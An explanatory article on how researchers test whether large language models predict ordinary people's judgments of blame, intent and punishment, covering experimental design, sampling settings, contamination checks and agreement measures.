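# Language models as predictors of how ordinary people judge blame, intent and punishment

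## Lay judgments of blame and what it means to predict them

A lay judgment of a harmful act is the opinion of someone without legal training on whether the person who did it meant to, whether they caused the harm, how much blame they deserve and what punishment would fit. Jurors make such judgments in court, and psychologists have collected such judgments for decades, mostly by asking people to rate short written cases. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same cases to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to see how closely their answers match people's.

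*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) opens with a case that separates these judgments. Hal and Peter each drive home drunk from a bar and lose control on a slick road. Hal hits a neighbour's tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced between two and a half and fifteen years in prison for vehicular manslaughter.

Hal and Peter intended to drive, but neither intended a collision. On a standard philosophical definition, a person brings about a result intentionally when they foresee it and want it; some philosophers add that it must come about by the means the person planned. Causation is the separate question of whether the act brought about the harm, and here the two men differ, since only Peter's driving killed anyone. The ice and the beer were necessary too, and psychologists use the term "causal selection"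 for picking one of several necessary events as "the" cause. Blame is the amount of fault a person deserves for what happened, and punishment is the penalty they should suffer for it. Someone can blame Hal and Peter equally and still want different sentences for them. Many experiments also ask how wrong the act was, and people often answer that question differently from the similar-sounding one about blame.

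### Four states of mind

Criminal law distinguishes more states of mind than intentional and unintentional. *Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental state that a crime requires. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US state legislatures, defines four such states. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code recommends that legislatures use only these terms and drop words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. The table lists the four states from most to least culpable.

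| Mental state | Test, for a result such as a death | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A driver steers at a rival in order to kill him |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A driver fleeing the police goes straight through a packed crossing, with no wish to kill anyone and no doubt that he will |
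| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | A driver knows he is drunk and the road icy, thinks about the danger and sets off anyway |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to see it is a gross deviation from the care of a reasonable person, the law's yardstick for conduct | A driver sets off with a frosted windscreen, and it never occurs to him that someone might be in the road |

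Peter was reckless if he was aware of the danger when he started the car and perhaps negligent if he was not. The same goes for Hal, because luck is not part of the definitions. The Code also treats "intentionally" as another word for "purposely". Ordinary people use the word more loosely. They call a foreseen bad side effect intentional more often than a foreseen good one, a pattern known as the side-effect effect. A model could therefore predict lay answers badly because it has learned the legal definition of intent.

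### Vignettes and mock juries

Researchers measure these judgments mainly with vignette experiments. A vignette is a short written case whose details the experimenter changes one at a time. In one of Cushman's vignettes, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class with a partner. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, she either thinks the heat will travel down the metal or doesn't, and the hand either is burned or isn't. That makes eight versions, or conditions. Cushman wrote eight such stories, 64 texts in all, and assigned them to readers at random. One group rated how wrong the behaviour was from 1 to 7, and another rated how much blame the person deserved. Random assignment lets the researcher attribute a difference in average ratings to the detail that changed.

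What Jenny believed accounted for 62% of the variation in wrongness ratings, and whether the hand burned accounted for 3%. For blame the figures were 50% and 22%, and for punishment 38% and 20%. The stories were the same for all three questions, so a model that predicts "moral judgment" well on one question may do poorly on another.

Judgments of blame also depend on whether each participant reads one version of a story or several. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) used two stories about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes. In one the child drowns, and in the other he is still standing there when she returns. When each participant read only one story, the drowning raised blame by 0.39 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). When participants read both, the effect fell to 0.24, and 87% of them gave the two mothers identical blame, but only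 64% gave them identical punishment. Kneer and Machery conclude that people judge blame much as they judge wrongness, and judge punishment differently, whereas Cushman had grouped blame with punishment. Anyone predicting what people think about bad luck therefore has to specify which of the two designs they mean.

A mock-jury study gives up some control for realism. Volunteers read a trial summary or watch a recording, with evidence from both sides and usually a judge's instructions on the law. Then they give a verdict, in some studies after deliberating as a group. The experimenter can still vary a detail, such as whether the defendant has a criminal record, but everything else in the trial also influences the verdict. A guilty or not guilty verdict also provides less information per person than a seven-point rating, so these studies need more people to detect the same effect. Mock verdicts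 have no consequences for a defendant, which may change how people decide. Real jurors hear only the case that happened. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* makes this point in explaining why outcomes sway blame. In that respect, an experiment that shows each person only one version of a case is closer to a courtroom.

The results matter to law for several reasons. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, point out that lay juries in the United States often decide whether someone took reasonable care, under instructions so open that jurors are likely to rely on their everyday understanding of the words. Some theorists also argue that criminal law should stay close to ordinary understanding, because people then comply more readily, have fair notice of what the law forbids, and live under rules with greater democratic legitimacy. The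 first point only describes what jurors do, so a reader can accept it without thinking that the jurors' idea of care is the right one.

### How a language model produces a rating

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose a researcher writes a prompt that contains Peter's story and a question about how much blame he deserves from 1 to 7, and ends with "Answer:". The model might assign a probability of 0.05 to "4", 0.25 to "5", 0.60 to "6" and 0.10 to "7". The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities and prints it. A researcher who can see the probabilities can instead compute the average rating directly, which is 5.75 in this invented example.

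A setting called temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If $z_k$ is the model's raw score for token $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the numbers above are for $T = 1$, where the answers have a standard deviation of 0.70, then lowering the temperature to $T = 0.5$ raises the probability of "6" to 0.83 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.41. At $T = 2$, the probability is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.91. The average hardly changes (5.87 at $T = 0.5$ and 5.65 at $T = 2$). The spread of a model's repeated answers therefore depends partly on the temperature the researcher chooses, which has no effect on how much the public disagrees about Peter.

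Many studies treat repeated runs of a model as if they were a sample of people. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, did so with four models of that year because they could not extract token probabilities from any of them. GPT-4's answers varied so little at the default temperature of 1 that the researchers raised it to 1.2. When a provider reveals token probabilities, researchers can use those directly. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" where they are available, and samples ten answers at temperature 1 where they are not.

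Pretraining fits the model's probabilities to a huge body of human writing. Developers then train the model further on human feedback, which makes the kinds of answers people rate highly more likely. Raters reward answers for being helpful and harmless, not for matching what a typical juror would say. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a hint of this difference in two now-obsolete OpenAI models, using 206 stories from published experiments, each with 25 yes-or-no human answers. The model trained on human feedback agreed with people on 41% of the causal stories, against 38% for its predecessor, a gap well within the margin of error. Its agreement on whether an act was morally permissible was 20%, down from its predecessor's 32%.

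Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the rating then depends on that text as well. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this with negligence cases, asking models how far they agreed with one statement about blame and another saying that punishment should be severe. Steering a model toward anger tended to raise both ratings when reasoning was on, as anger does in people. With reasoning off, the effect shrank or vanished in some models and reversed in others, so a finding about a model in one setting may not hold in the other.

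### Four different targets

Suppose 500 people have rated how much blame Peter deserves, and another 500 have rated Hal. A model could be used to predict the average rating for Peter, the effect of swapping the tree for the girl (the difference between the two averages), the spread of the 500 ratings for Peter, or one particular person's rating. People who say that a model "predicts human judgment" often have evidence that it predicts one of these but want to use it to predict another.

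Studies usually compare a model's average ratings with people's, and a high correlation between those averages can make the model seem more accurate than it is. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with people who judged a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Across those four versions, the models' average ratings of the physician's character correlated with those of one human sample at 0.90 to 0.95. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached 0.92 even though it gave the physician almost the same rating for keeping silent (4.09 on a six-point scale) as for going to the press (4.08).

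A model can also come close to both averages and still get the effect wrong. Suppose people give Hal 4.0 and Peter 5.0. A model that answers 4.4 and 4.6 misses each average by 0.4, but it predicts an effect of 0.2 when the true effect is 1.0. A model that answers 5.5 and 6.5 overestimates each average by 1.5 but predicts the effect exactly.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show this on a large scale. They had three small, older models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models matched individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, with 1.07 times the error, but had 2.10 times the regressions' error on the effects of the messages. The prompt that best matched individual answers also increased the error on effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.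 The experiment was about climate messages rather than blame, but the arithmetic behind the result applies to any rating.

Language models can still predict some experimental effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 US survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, as good as human forecasters or better. But correlation ignores scale, so a model that doubled every effect would score just as high. A high correlation is therefore enough to help someone choose which of several arguments to test on real people, but it doesn't show that the model can predict how many months a detail adds to a sentence.

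The spread of judgments matters most when people have to agree, as on a jury. An average rating of 4 could mean that everyone answered 4 or that half answered 1 and half answered 7, and a jury drawn from the divided public might never reach a verdict. Model answers usually vary less than human ones, which researchers call variance compression. In Wu and Dreher's data, between 45% and 71% of each model's responses gave the top score on all three questions about whether the physician acted from duty. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center found that simulated survey respondents made some answers look nearly universal while exaggerating the differences between demographic groups. A simulated jury pool with both faults would understate disagreement within groups and overstate it between them.

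One particular person's answer is the hardest to predict. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy, defined as one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's length, was 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only fourteen demographic facts about each person and 0.734 with no personal information, while random numbers scored 0.629. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts was only 0.20.

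Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, that personas built from people's survey histories brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one but were still limited at predicting individuals. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found one reason for this in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, which tested older models on personality questionnaires. The models often answered near the middle of the scale, which keeps the average error low but predicts people at the ends poorly. This matters to a trial lawyer who wants to know how one juror will vote, because that juror is usually someone at an end.

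### Predicting a judgment and deciding a case

Even a perfect prediction of lay judgment would not establish whether someone is legally guilty. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), a piece on simulated survey respondents, distinguishes measuring an opinion, which is a fuzzy psychological aggregate, from forecasting an event that someone can later count. "How much does the public blame Peter?" is a measurement question, and only asking more people can check the answer. "Will this jury convict Peter?" is a forecasting question, and the verdict provides the answer. "Is Peter guilty?" is neither. A court answers it by finding facts from evidence and applying a rule, and the answer can be wrong even if everyone in the county agrees with it.

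English lawyers have long pictured the reasonable person as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus, an ordinary London bus. In a 2014 case that Tobia and colleagues quote, the UK Supreme Court called it "misconceived" to have actual passengers testify about what they would have done or foreseen, because the reasonable person is a legal standard that the court applies. On that view, a model's estimate of what passengers would say is also irrelevant. American practice leaves more to the jury's own sense of care, so the same estimate could help a lawyer there forecast a verdict, though it would not show that the verdict was correct.

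A model that predicts jurors' judgments of negligence well has to reproduce their hindsight bias, even though a court applying the legal definition has to avoid it. Negligence depends on how large the risk was when the person acted, but people judge a harm more foreseeable once they know it happened. Kneer and Machery asked participants how likely an accident had been when a mother left her child in the bathroom. Those who read that the child drowned said 59% on average, and those who read that he was fine said 47%.

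## Setting up a comparison between a model and human participants

A researcher can test whether a model predicts lay judgments by giving it the stories and questions from an experiment that people have already completed, then comparing its answers with theirs. Almeida and colleagues did this with eight existing experiments and four models from 2023 (GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b). Those models are obsolete, but anyone testing a current model has to make the same choices, in roughly the following order.

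### Choose the human study

Almeida and colleagues picked experiments that were important in their fields, had publicly available stories and data, and could show whether models and people respond to the same features of a case. They admit they had no systematic rule for choosing. The eight experiments covered intentional side effects, deception, moral values, rule-breaking, consent, causation and hindsight (two experiments).

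A researcher needs the original stories because small changes in wording can change the answers, and needs each participant's answers because averages don't show how much people disagreed. The researcher also needs to know who the participants were. In the rule-breaking experiment they were 127 students on an introductory law course at an Irish university, so a model that matches their answers may not match those of jurors.

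A small human sample is a poor benchmark for a model. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) had models simulate 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on feelings about African-Americans and European-Americans. Among the real people, the two scores correlated at 0.26. When Cummins repeatedly split these people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The correlations in the simulated samples typically differed from the human correlation by 0.26, so on these data an average simulation looked about as good as a second small group of people.

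Errors in converting an experiment for a model can also look like errors by the model. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format and gave them to 50 models. To check the conversions, they reran 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new human averages matched the original ones with an $R^2$ (squared correlation) of 0.84, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62. Most of the model's shortfall therefore came from the model, not from faulty conversions or unreliable human data.

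### Match what each participant saw

If each person read only one version of a story, each run of the model should too. In the hindsight experiments, Almeida and colleagues had human data for two designs, one in which each person read a single outcome and one in which each person read both. For the first design, each run of the model included one outcome, either neutral or bad. The researchers first asked the model how likely the harm was, then pasted that question and the model's answer into a new prompt with the outcome and asked for six ratings. For the second design, they gave the model both outcomes and asked for twelve ratings.

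A model has no memory between requests unless the researcher supplies one. People remember their earlier answers as they work through a multi-page questionnaire, so each new prompt to the model should include the previous questions and answers. The researcher then clears this history before simulating the next participant. If people saw ten questions on one page, the model should get all ten in one prompt.

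A researcher who wants to predict jurors should usually show each respondent only one version of a case. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this with both models and people in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. Each model answered each version of a dilemma in a separate session, and each of the 132 human participants saw only one version of any dilemma.

### Write the prompt and the answer format

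The prompt has to establish whose answer the researcher wants. Almeida and colleagues told each model that it was an artificial intelligence using psychological scales to react to stories, and that it should return only a number. In CogGym, the prompt described the model as a participant in a cognitive science experiment and asked for a number and a brief reason. A model could reasonably answer differently as an AI than as a participant.

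Researchers can also ask a model to predict what share of people would choose each answer. Wu and colleagues compared such forecasts from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the answers it gave when run ten times as a participant. On a scale from 0 (model and human answers have the same distribution) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch), the typical text experiment scored 0.11 with the forecast and 0.29 with repeated runs. Repeated runs did worse mainly because the model kept giving nearly the same answer. The forecast is the better starting point for estimating how divided the public is. But it may also encourage the model to recall published results, which makes the checks for memorized material more important.

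A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person of a stated age, sex, politics or background. Wu and Dreher drew an age, gender and student status for each run, in proportions close to those in their human samples. They also told the model that it was a member of the German public and not an expert in ethics, law or psychology. Telling the model that it is not an expert is sensible for any test of lay judgment, because it may otherwise apply the legal definition of a word like "intentional".

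The demographic details made little difference. Adding 15.7 years to the persona's age moved a model's average rating of the physician's motives by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), which tested both demographic and psychological profiles, likewise reports that personas sometimes made answers slightly more varied, but never as varied as people's. In Cummins's data, detailed demographics did help models rank participants by score, though the best correlation was only 0.40. Persona prompts are therefore worth trying when the human data record the same facts about each participant, because the researcher can then check whether the personas help. A run without personas should come first, as the baseline.

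### Set the temperature and the number of runs

After a few trial runs, Almeida and colleagues set the temperature to 1.2 for GPT-4, 0.95 for Gemini Pro and 0.85 for the other two models. These values aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4's scale went up to 2 and the others' only to 1, and the researchers found that the same value affected different models differently. Sauter and Schirmer used 1 throughout, which is a reasonable default because it samples from the model's own probabilities without reshaping them. If a researcher raises the temperature until the model's answers vary as much as people's, the match in spread doesn't count as a successful prediction on the same cases, because the temperature was chosen to produce it.

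Temperature can also affect relationships between answers. In one of Cummins's set-ups, an old OpenAI model's answers gave a correlation of 0.24 between the two questionnaires, close to the true 0.26. With everything else unchanged, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 gave 0.00 and raising it to 1.5 gave −0.18. Some of this variation is chance, since a correlation across 85 simulated people has a standard error of about 0.11. But a researcher who had tried only a temperature of 1 would have reported a nearly exact match.

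The right number of runs depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Wu and colleagues ran one model between 5 and 50 times per question, and its average $R^2$ across the text experiments stayed at 0.48 or 0.49. That figure averages over many questions, so errors in single answers largely cancel out. Estimates for a single condition need more runs. Almeida and colleagues usually collected 100 responses per model for a whole experiment, which left about six for each of the sixteen conditions in their causation experiment. The models' answers in that experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points, so an average of six has a standard error of almost 0.6. For the consent experiment they doubled the total to 200 because each condition would otherwise have had too few responses. Wu and Dreher collected 200 per condition.

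More runs make the estimate of the model's average more precise, but they don't increase the number of participants. Wu and Dreher describe the runs as repeated samples from one system. If a significance test treats 10,000 runs as 10,000 respondents, almost any difference will be statistically significant, including differences that would disappear with another model or a slightly different prompt.

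### Decide whether the model should reason first

Many models that reason before answering let the user turn the reasoning off or adjust its length. The evidence so far suggests that reasoning does little to improve a simulation. Sauter and Schirmer turned it off for their main results and found only marginal differences when they turned it on. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) had models predict where people would click first on a web page. GPT-5.2 with reasoning ranked the options slightly more like people did than the baseline model without reasoning (an average agreement of 0.30 against 0.27), but its answers to the closed questions that followed were further from people's. In CogGym, which turned reasoning on for models that offered it, GPT-5.2 had an average $R^2$ of 0.51 on text experiments, and the much older GPT-4o had 0.52. CogGym covers only models released by April 2026, so newer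 ones may do better.

A model's hidden reasoning also counts toward the limit on how much it may write, so the model can reach the limit before answering and return nothing. Wu and Dreher allowed their two reasoning models 4,000 tokens, compared with 600 for the others, and retried any empty response.

### Record refusals and invalid answers

Models sometimes refuse to judge a case, write an essay when the prompt asks for a number, or answer 40 on a scale that ends at 7. The table shows how many responses were usable in five of the experiments that Almeida and colleagues repeated.

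| Experiment | Attempted | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 | Gemini Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional side effects | 100 | 100 | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| Moral values questionnaire | 100 | 100 | 25 | 23 | 47 |
| Hindsight, one outcome per run | 100 | 99 | 77 | 54 | 28 |
| Hindsight, both outcomes | 100 | 99 | 86 | 90 | 27 |
| Consent | 200 | 199 | dropped | 145 | 122 |

Gemini Pro's 28 responses in the first hindsight experiment amount to about 14 per outcome, and the researchers suspected that the model wasn't handling the task properly. The count was this low even though, when a model answered between 10 and 70 on a seven-point question, they divided the answer by ten and kept it.

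Missing answers can also bias a result. Claude 2.1 gave no valid answer to any of the stories about sexual consent, so its remaining answers covered only medical treatment and police searches. A homicide study would have a similar problem if a model refused more often when the victim was a child, because the two conditions would then differ in which runs gave valid answers as well as in the victim. Researchers therefore need to report the number of invalid answers for each condition, not only the total.

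Current models follow formats more reliably. In Cummins's study, which included models from 2025, the typical set-up returned complete data for every simulated person, though one set-up did so for only 21%. Cummins excluded set-ups that failed for more than half of the people, and argues that refusals are part of a set-up's performance. Sauter and Schirmer sorted free-form replies with fixed text rules, then used another language model to classify the rest as choices, refusals or invalid answers. Before seeing the results, researchers should write down whatever rules they will use to exclude set-ups and classify replies.

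### Vary the wording and fix the model version

A model may pick whichever option comes first, or answer "Which do you choose?" differently from "Do you choose A or B?". To control for this, Sauter and Schirmer asked about each dilemma in three forms and with the two answers in both orders, ten times per combination, and averaged the 60 responses. Almeida and colleagues reversed the options on a question about political views in half of their runs, because an earlier OpenAI model had answered "conservative" with one order and "liberal" with the other. Their four models passed this check, mostly by answering "moderate" every time.

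Researchers who average over wordings still face the larger choices of model, temperature, persona and how to group questions. Cummins combined a few options for each of these into 252 set-ups, all defensible. The estimated correlation between the two questionnaires ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across these set-ups. Those at temperature 0 covered the same range, so temperature alone can't explain the spread. No set-up stood out as a good one, since those that ranked people well tended to be no better, or even worse, at recovering the correlation. Cummins also tried 66 alternatives to the set-up of a well-known 2023 study, and the study's measure of agreement with people ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across them.

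Researchers can avoid tuning the main set-up to the human answers it is tested against by choosing it before they look at those answers, or by choosing it on one group of cases and testing it on another. If they also report results from several other set-ups, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

A result also applies to a particular version of a model. Almeida and colleagues specify "gpt-4-0314", a fixed release, whereas "GPT-4" could mean any of several. Wu and Dreher also used a dated release of GPT-4o, but they accessed DeepSeek-V3 under the general name "deepseek-chat", which the company can switch to a newer model without notice. Where no fixed version exists, researchers can at least log the date of every query, as Sauter and Schirmer did. Exact repetition may still be impossible, because *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that models running on a provider's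 servers gave somewhat different answers from run to run even at temperature 0.

### Check whether the model has seen the case before

A famous story may be in the model's training data together with the published results, a problem known as contamination. Psychologists have discussed one such story since 2003, in which a company chairman approves a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. Most people say that he harmed it intentionally. A model that gives the same answer may have learned how people judge side effects, which would help it predict their judgments in new cases, or it may only be repeating the published result for this story.

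Researchers can check for memorization by questioning the model directly. Wu and colleagues removed identifying details from 175 experiments and asked models to name the paper each came from, without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. Gemini did not match people significantly better on the experiments whose titles it recalled more closely. This is reassuring, but a model could have memorized a result without the paper's title. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tested memory of the result. It gave the model a study's reference and main claim without the data, asked for the effect size, and flagged any answer within 0.05 of the published Cohen's *d*. However, a model that predicts people well would sometimes get that close without having memorized the result.

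Another approach is to leave out part of the material and see whether the model can fill it in. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this test and the assumption that models give unusually uniform answers to material they have seen. Uniform answers are poor evidence of contamination for moral questions, which models tend to answer uniformly anyway. Almeida and colleagues saw near-uniform, human-like answers both on the chairman story and on a deception experiment that its author had not yet published. Standard questionnaires are especially risky. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires and found that models could recall the items, score them correctly, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

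Rewording a case helps counter a model's memory of the exact text, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports for a standard set of exam questions. If the model's knowledge doesn't depend on the exact wording, only new material can reveal that it is relying on memory.

A good test includes rewordings that should change the answer as well as ones that shouldn't. If the chairman becomes the head of a fishing fleet whose new nets will kill seals, people's judgments should stay much the same. If only a few words change, so that the chairman now believes a report saying the programme is harmless, their judgments should change sharply. Cummins cites a 2025 study by Schröder and others that made small wording changes that altered the meaning of moral scenarios. People adjusted their ratings to the new meaning, while the models gave nearly the same ratings as before.

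### Write new cases from a template

Writing hundreds of new cases by hand is slow, and an unguided language model may write cases that differ in more than the intended detail. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods. They began with a diagram of what causes what, turned it into a template with blanks, and had GPT-4 fill them in.

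In one of their cases, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which will deprive residents of a place they love for a while. The template varies three things:

- The closure is either a means to the improvement or a side effect of the work.
- It either depends on what Noor does or will happen anyway, because the city has ordered construction.
- Noor either renovates the park or fails to stop a colleague from doing so.

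Each scenario had eight versions, so 50 scenarios gave 400 stories. GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell a means from a side effect, so the researchers generated the means and side-effect versions in separate requests and checked them by hand. Software then assembled the four remaining combinations for each.

Before any model was tested, 80 people rated how good or bad the consequences were in ten of the scenarios. The researchers kept only versions in which both the harm and the benefit were mild, because severe harm can outweigh everything else in a story. Another 100 people then rated whether the act was permissible and whether the person intended the harm, with 20 ratings for each story. GPT-4 responded to each story 20 times and Claude 2.1 five times.

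The results of such a test are best read one factor at a time. People found the act less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was avoidable and when it was a means to an end. Both models' ratings moved in the same directions. People did not judge doing harm more harshly than allowing it, although earlier research suggested they would. This may be because, in the stories about allowing harm, Noor can prevent it only by interfering with a colleague's work. The result is still useful for testing models, because a model that merely repeated the textbook finding would have predicted harsher judgments of doing harm, and neither model showed a clear difference. However, the models could have missed this detail altogether, so their agreement with people on the other two factors is stronger evidence. GPT-4 also wrote the stories on which it was later tested, and it would be safer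 to have a different model write them.

Sauter and Schirmer made new versions of existing dilemmas by having GPT-4o add a sentence or change a few words, then reviewed the results. The changes spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, described the victims' suffering, or replaced strangers with family. Making the victims family members changed people's answers most, raising the share who would break the rule by 12 percentage points, whereas most models responded most to the stated benefits. One small, older model agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, yet the shifts in its answers between versions matched people's better than those of several models with higher agreement. The human survey covered only 20 of the 302 dilemmas, so these comparisons are rough, but they are a good reason to collect human answers to every version of a new case.

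## Scoring agreement and correcting the error

Once people and a model have rated the same cases, a researcher needs to measure how well their ratings agree. A model can score well on any common measure and still be useless for some purpose, so the choice of measure depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Researchers can also use a small set of human ratings to correct the average of a much larger set of model ratings.

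### Correlation, slope and mean error

Suppose a vignette has four versions, and people's average blame ratings for them are 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale. The table scores three invented models against these averages.

| Model | Average ratings | Correlation | Slope | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exaggerating | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Shifted | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0, 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
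| Flat | 4, 4, 4, 4 | undefined | 0 | 0.5 |

A correlation measures how closely the model's average ratings, plotted against people's, follow a straight line. The exaggerating model's points lie exactly on a rising line, so its correlation is 1, the highest possible, even though it rates the last version 7 and people rate it 4.5. Adding a constant to all of a model's ratings, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged.

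The slope is the change in the model's average rating for each one-point change in people's average rating. The exaggerating model's average changes by two points for every half-point change in people's, so its slope is 4. The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. This model misses by 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5 points, which averages 1.5. If the researcher kept the signs, the misses would mostly cancel and the average would be 0.25.

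The flat model has the smallest error of the three because 4 is close to all of the human averages. But a lawyer couldn't use it to find out which version of the facts makes people blame the defendant most. The lawyer could get the right answer from the shifted model, even though its error is twice as large.

A researcher who has some human ratings can often correct an exaggerating model by fitting a line that predicts people's average ratings from the model's ratings. In this example the line is 2.75 + 0.25 × (model's rating), which reproduces all four human averages exactly. Real data never fit this well, and a line fitted to one set of cases may not fit another. No line can correct the flat model, because it gives the same rating to cases that people rate differently.

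Human answers are also noisy, which limits how well any model can score. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to allow for this. A team led by Joon Sung Park simulated 1,000 people from interviews with them, then divided the simulations' accuracy by how accurately the same people repeated their own survey answers two weeks later, which gave 85%. If people had repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68%. The 85% figure is a fair way to compare models, but in that example someone relying on the predictions would still be wrong 32% of the time.

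### Effect sizes

Experimenters usually care most about effects, and a predicted effect can be scored simply by dividing it by the human one. Between the first and last versions above, the exaggerating model's rating rises by 6 points and people's rating rises by 1.5, a ratio of 4. The ratio becomes erratic when people show almost no effect. If the model predicts an effect of 0.5 points and people show 0.05, the ratio is 10, but if a slightly different group of people shows −0.05, it is −10. The difference between the two effects is then more informative. Experiments that vary many details at once often use the average marginal component effect, which is the effect of one detail averaged over all combinations of the others.

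The ratio also depends on the units. Psychologists often report effects as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the ratings within each version:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

Suppose people give an average blame rating of 5.0 to Peter, who killed the girl, and 4.0 to Hal, who hit the tree, with a standard deviation of 2. Then *d* is 0.5. If a model gives the same averages with a standard deviation of 1, its *d* is 1.0. Halving the standard deviation doubles *d*, although the girl's death adds one point of blame in both cases.

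*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a Chinese experiment on a fatal crash in a partly automated car. The human driver causes the crash in one version, and the automated driving system causes it in the other. The original 325 participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 1 to 10, and GPT-4, a 2023 model, answered the same questions in about 180 separate chats.

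| Judgment | Respondents | Automated system and its maker | Human driver | Difference | Cohen's *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blame | People | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Blame | GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Causal responsibility | People | 7.90 | 7.22 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Causal responsibility | GPT-4 | 9.73 | 9.32 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

For blame, GPT-4's effect was 1.4 times as large as people's in points but 3.7 times as large in *d*. For causal responsibility, its effect was smaller than people's in points but twice as large in *d*. The two measures differ because *d* divides the effect by the standard deviation, which was between 1.6 and 2.1 for people and between 0.5 and 0.7 for GPT-4. A reader who saw only *d* would conclude that GPT-4 exaggerated both effects, so researchers should also report effects in points and both standard deviations.

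### The spread of answers

The simplest test for variance compression, the tendency of model answers to vary less than human ones, is to compare standard deviations. The comparison has to be made within each version of a case, because differences between versions also add to the overall spread. If the exaggerating model always gave the same rating to a given version, its ratings would have a standard deviation of zero within each version but 2.2 across all four. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 within each version, theirs would be only 1.6 across all four, and the model would wrongly appear to give more varied answers than people.

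Earlier research had found a "correct answer" effect, in which an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family answered some questions about politics and moral philosophy almost as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2. Almeida and colleagues compared standard deviations within conditions to find out whether this was specific to that family. They found that other companies' models also exaggerated human effects, partly because their answers varied less than people's. The problem persists in newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave nearly identical answers in CogGym.

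A model's usual answer need not be the most common human one. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites a study of bilingual students who read about a runaway trolley. 39% of them chose to do nothing, 34% chose to divert the trolley with a switch and 27% chose to push a man in front of it. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch, so a simulated jury made of either model would unanimously pick an option that about two thirds of the students did not choose.

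Two groups can also have the same average and standard deviation but different patterns of answers, so some researchers compare whole distributions. Hullman and colleagues list several measures for this, including total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions identical. In the trolley example, this distance is 0.66 for a model that always chooses the switch.

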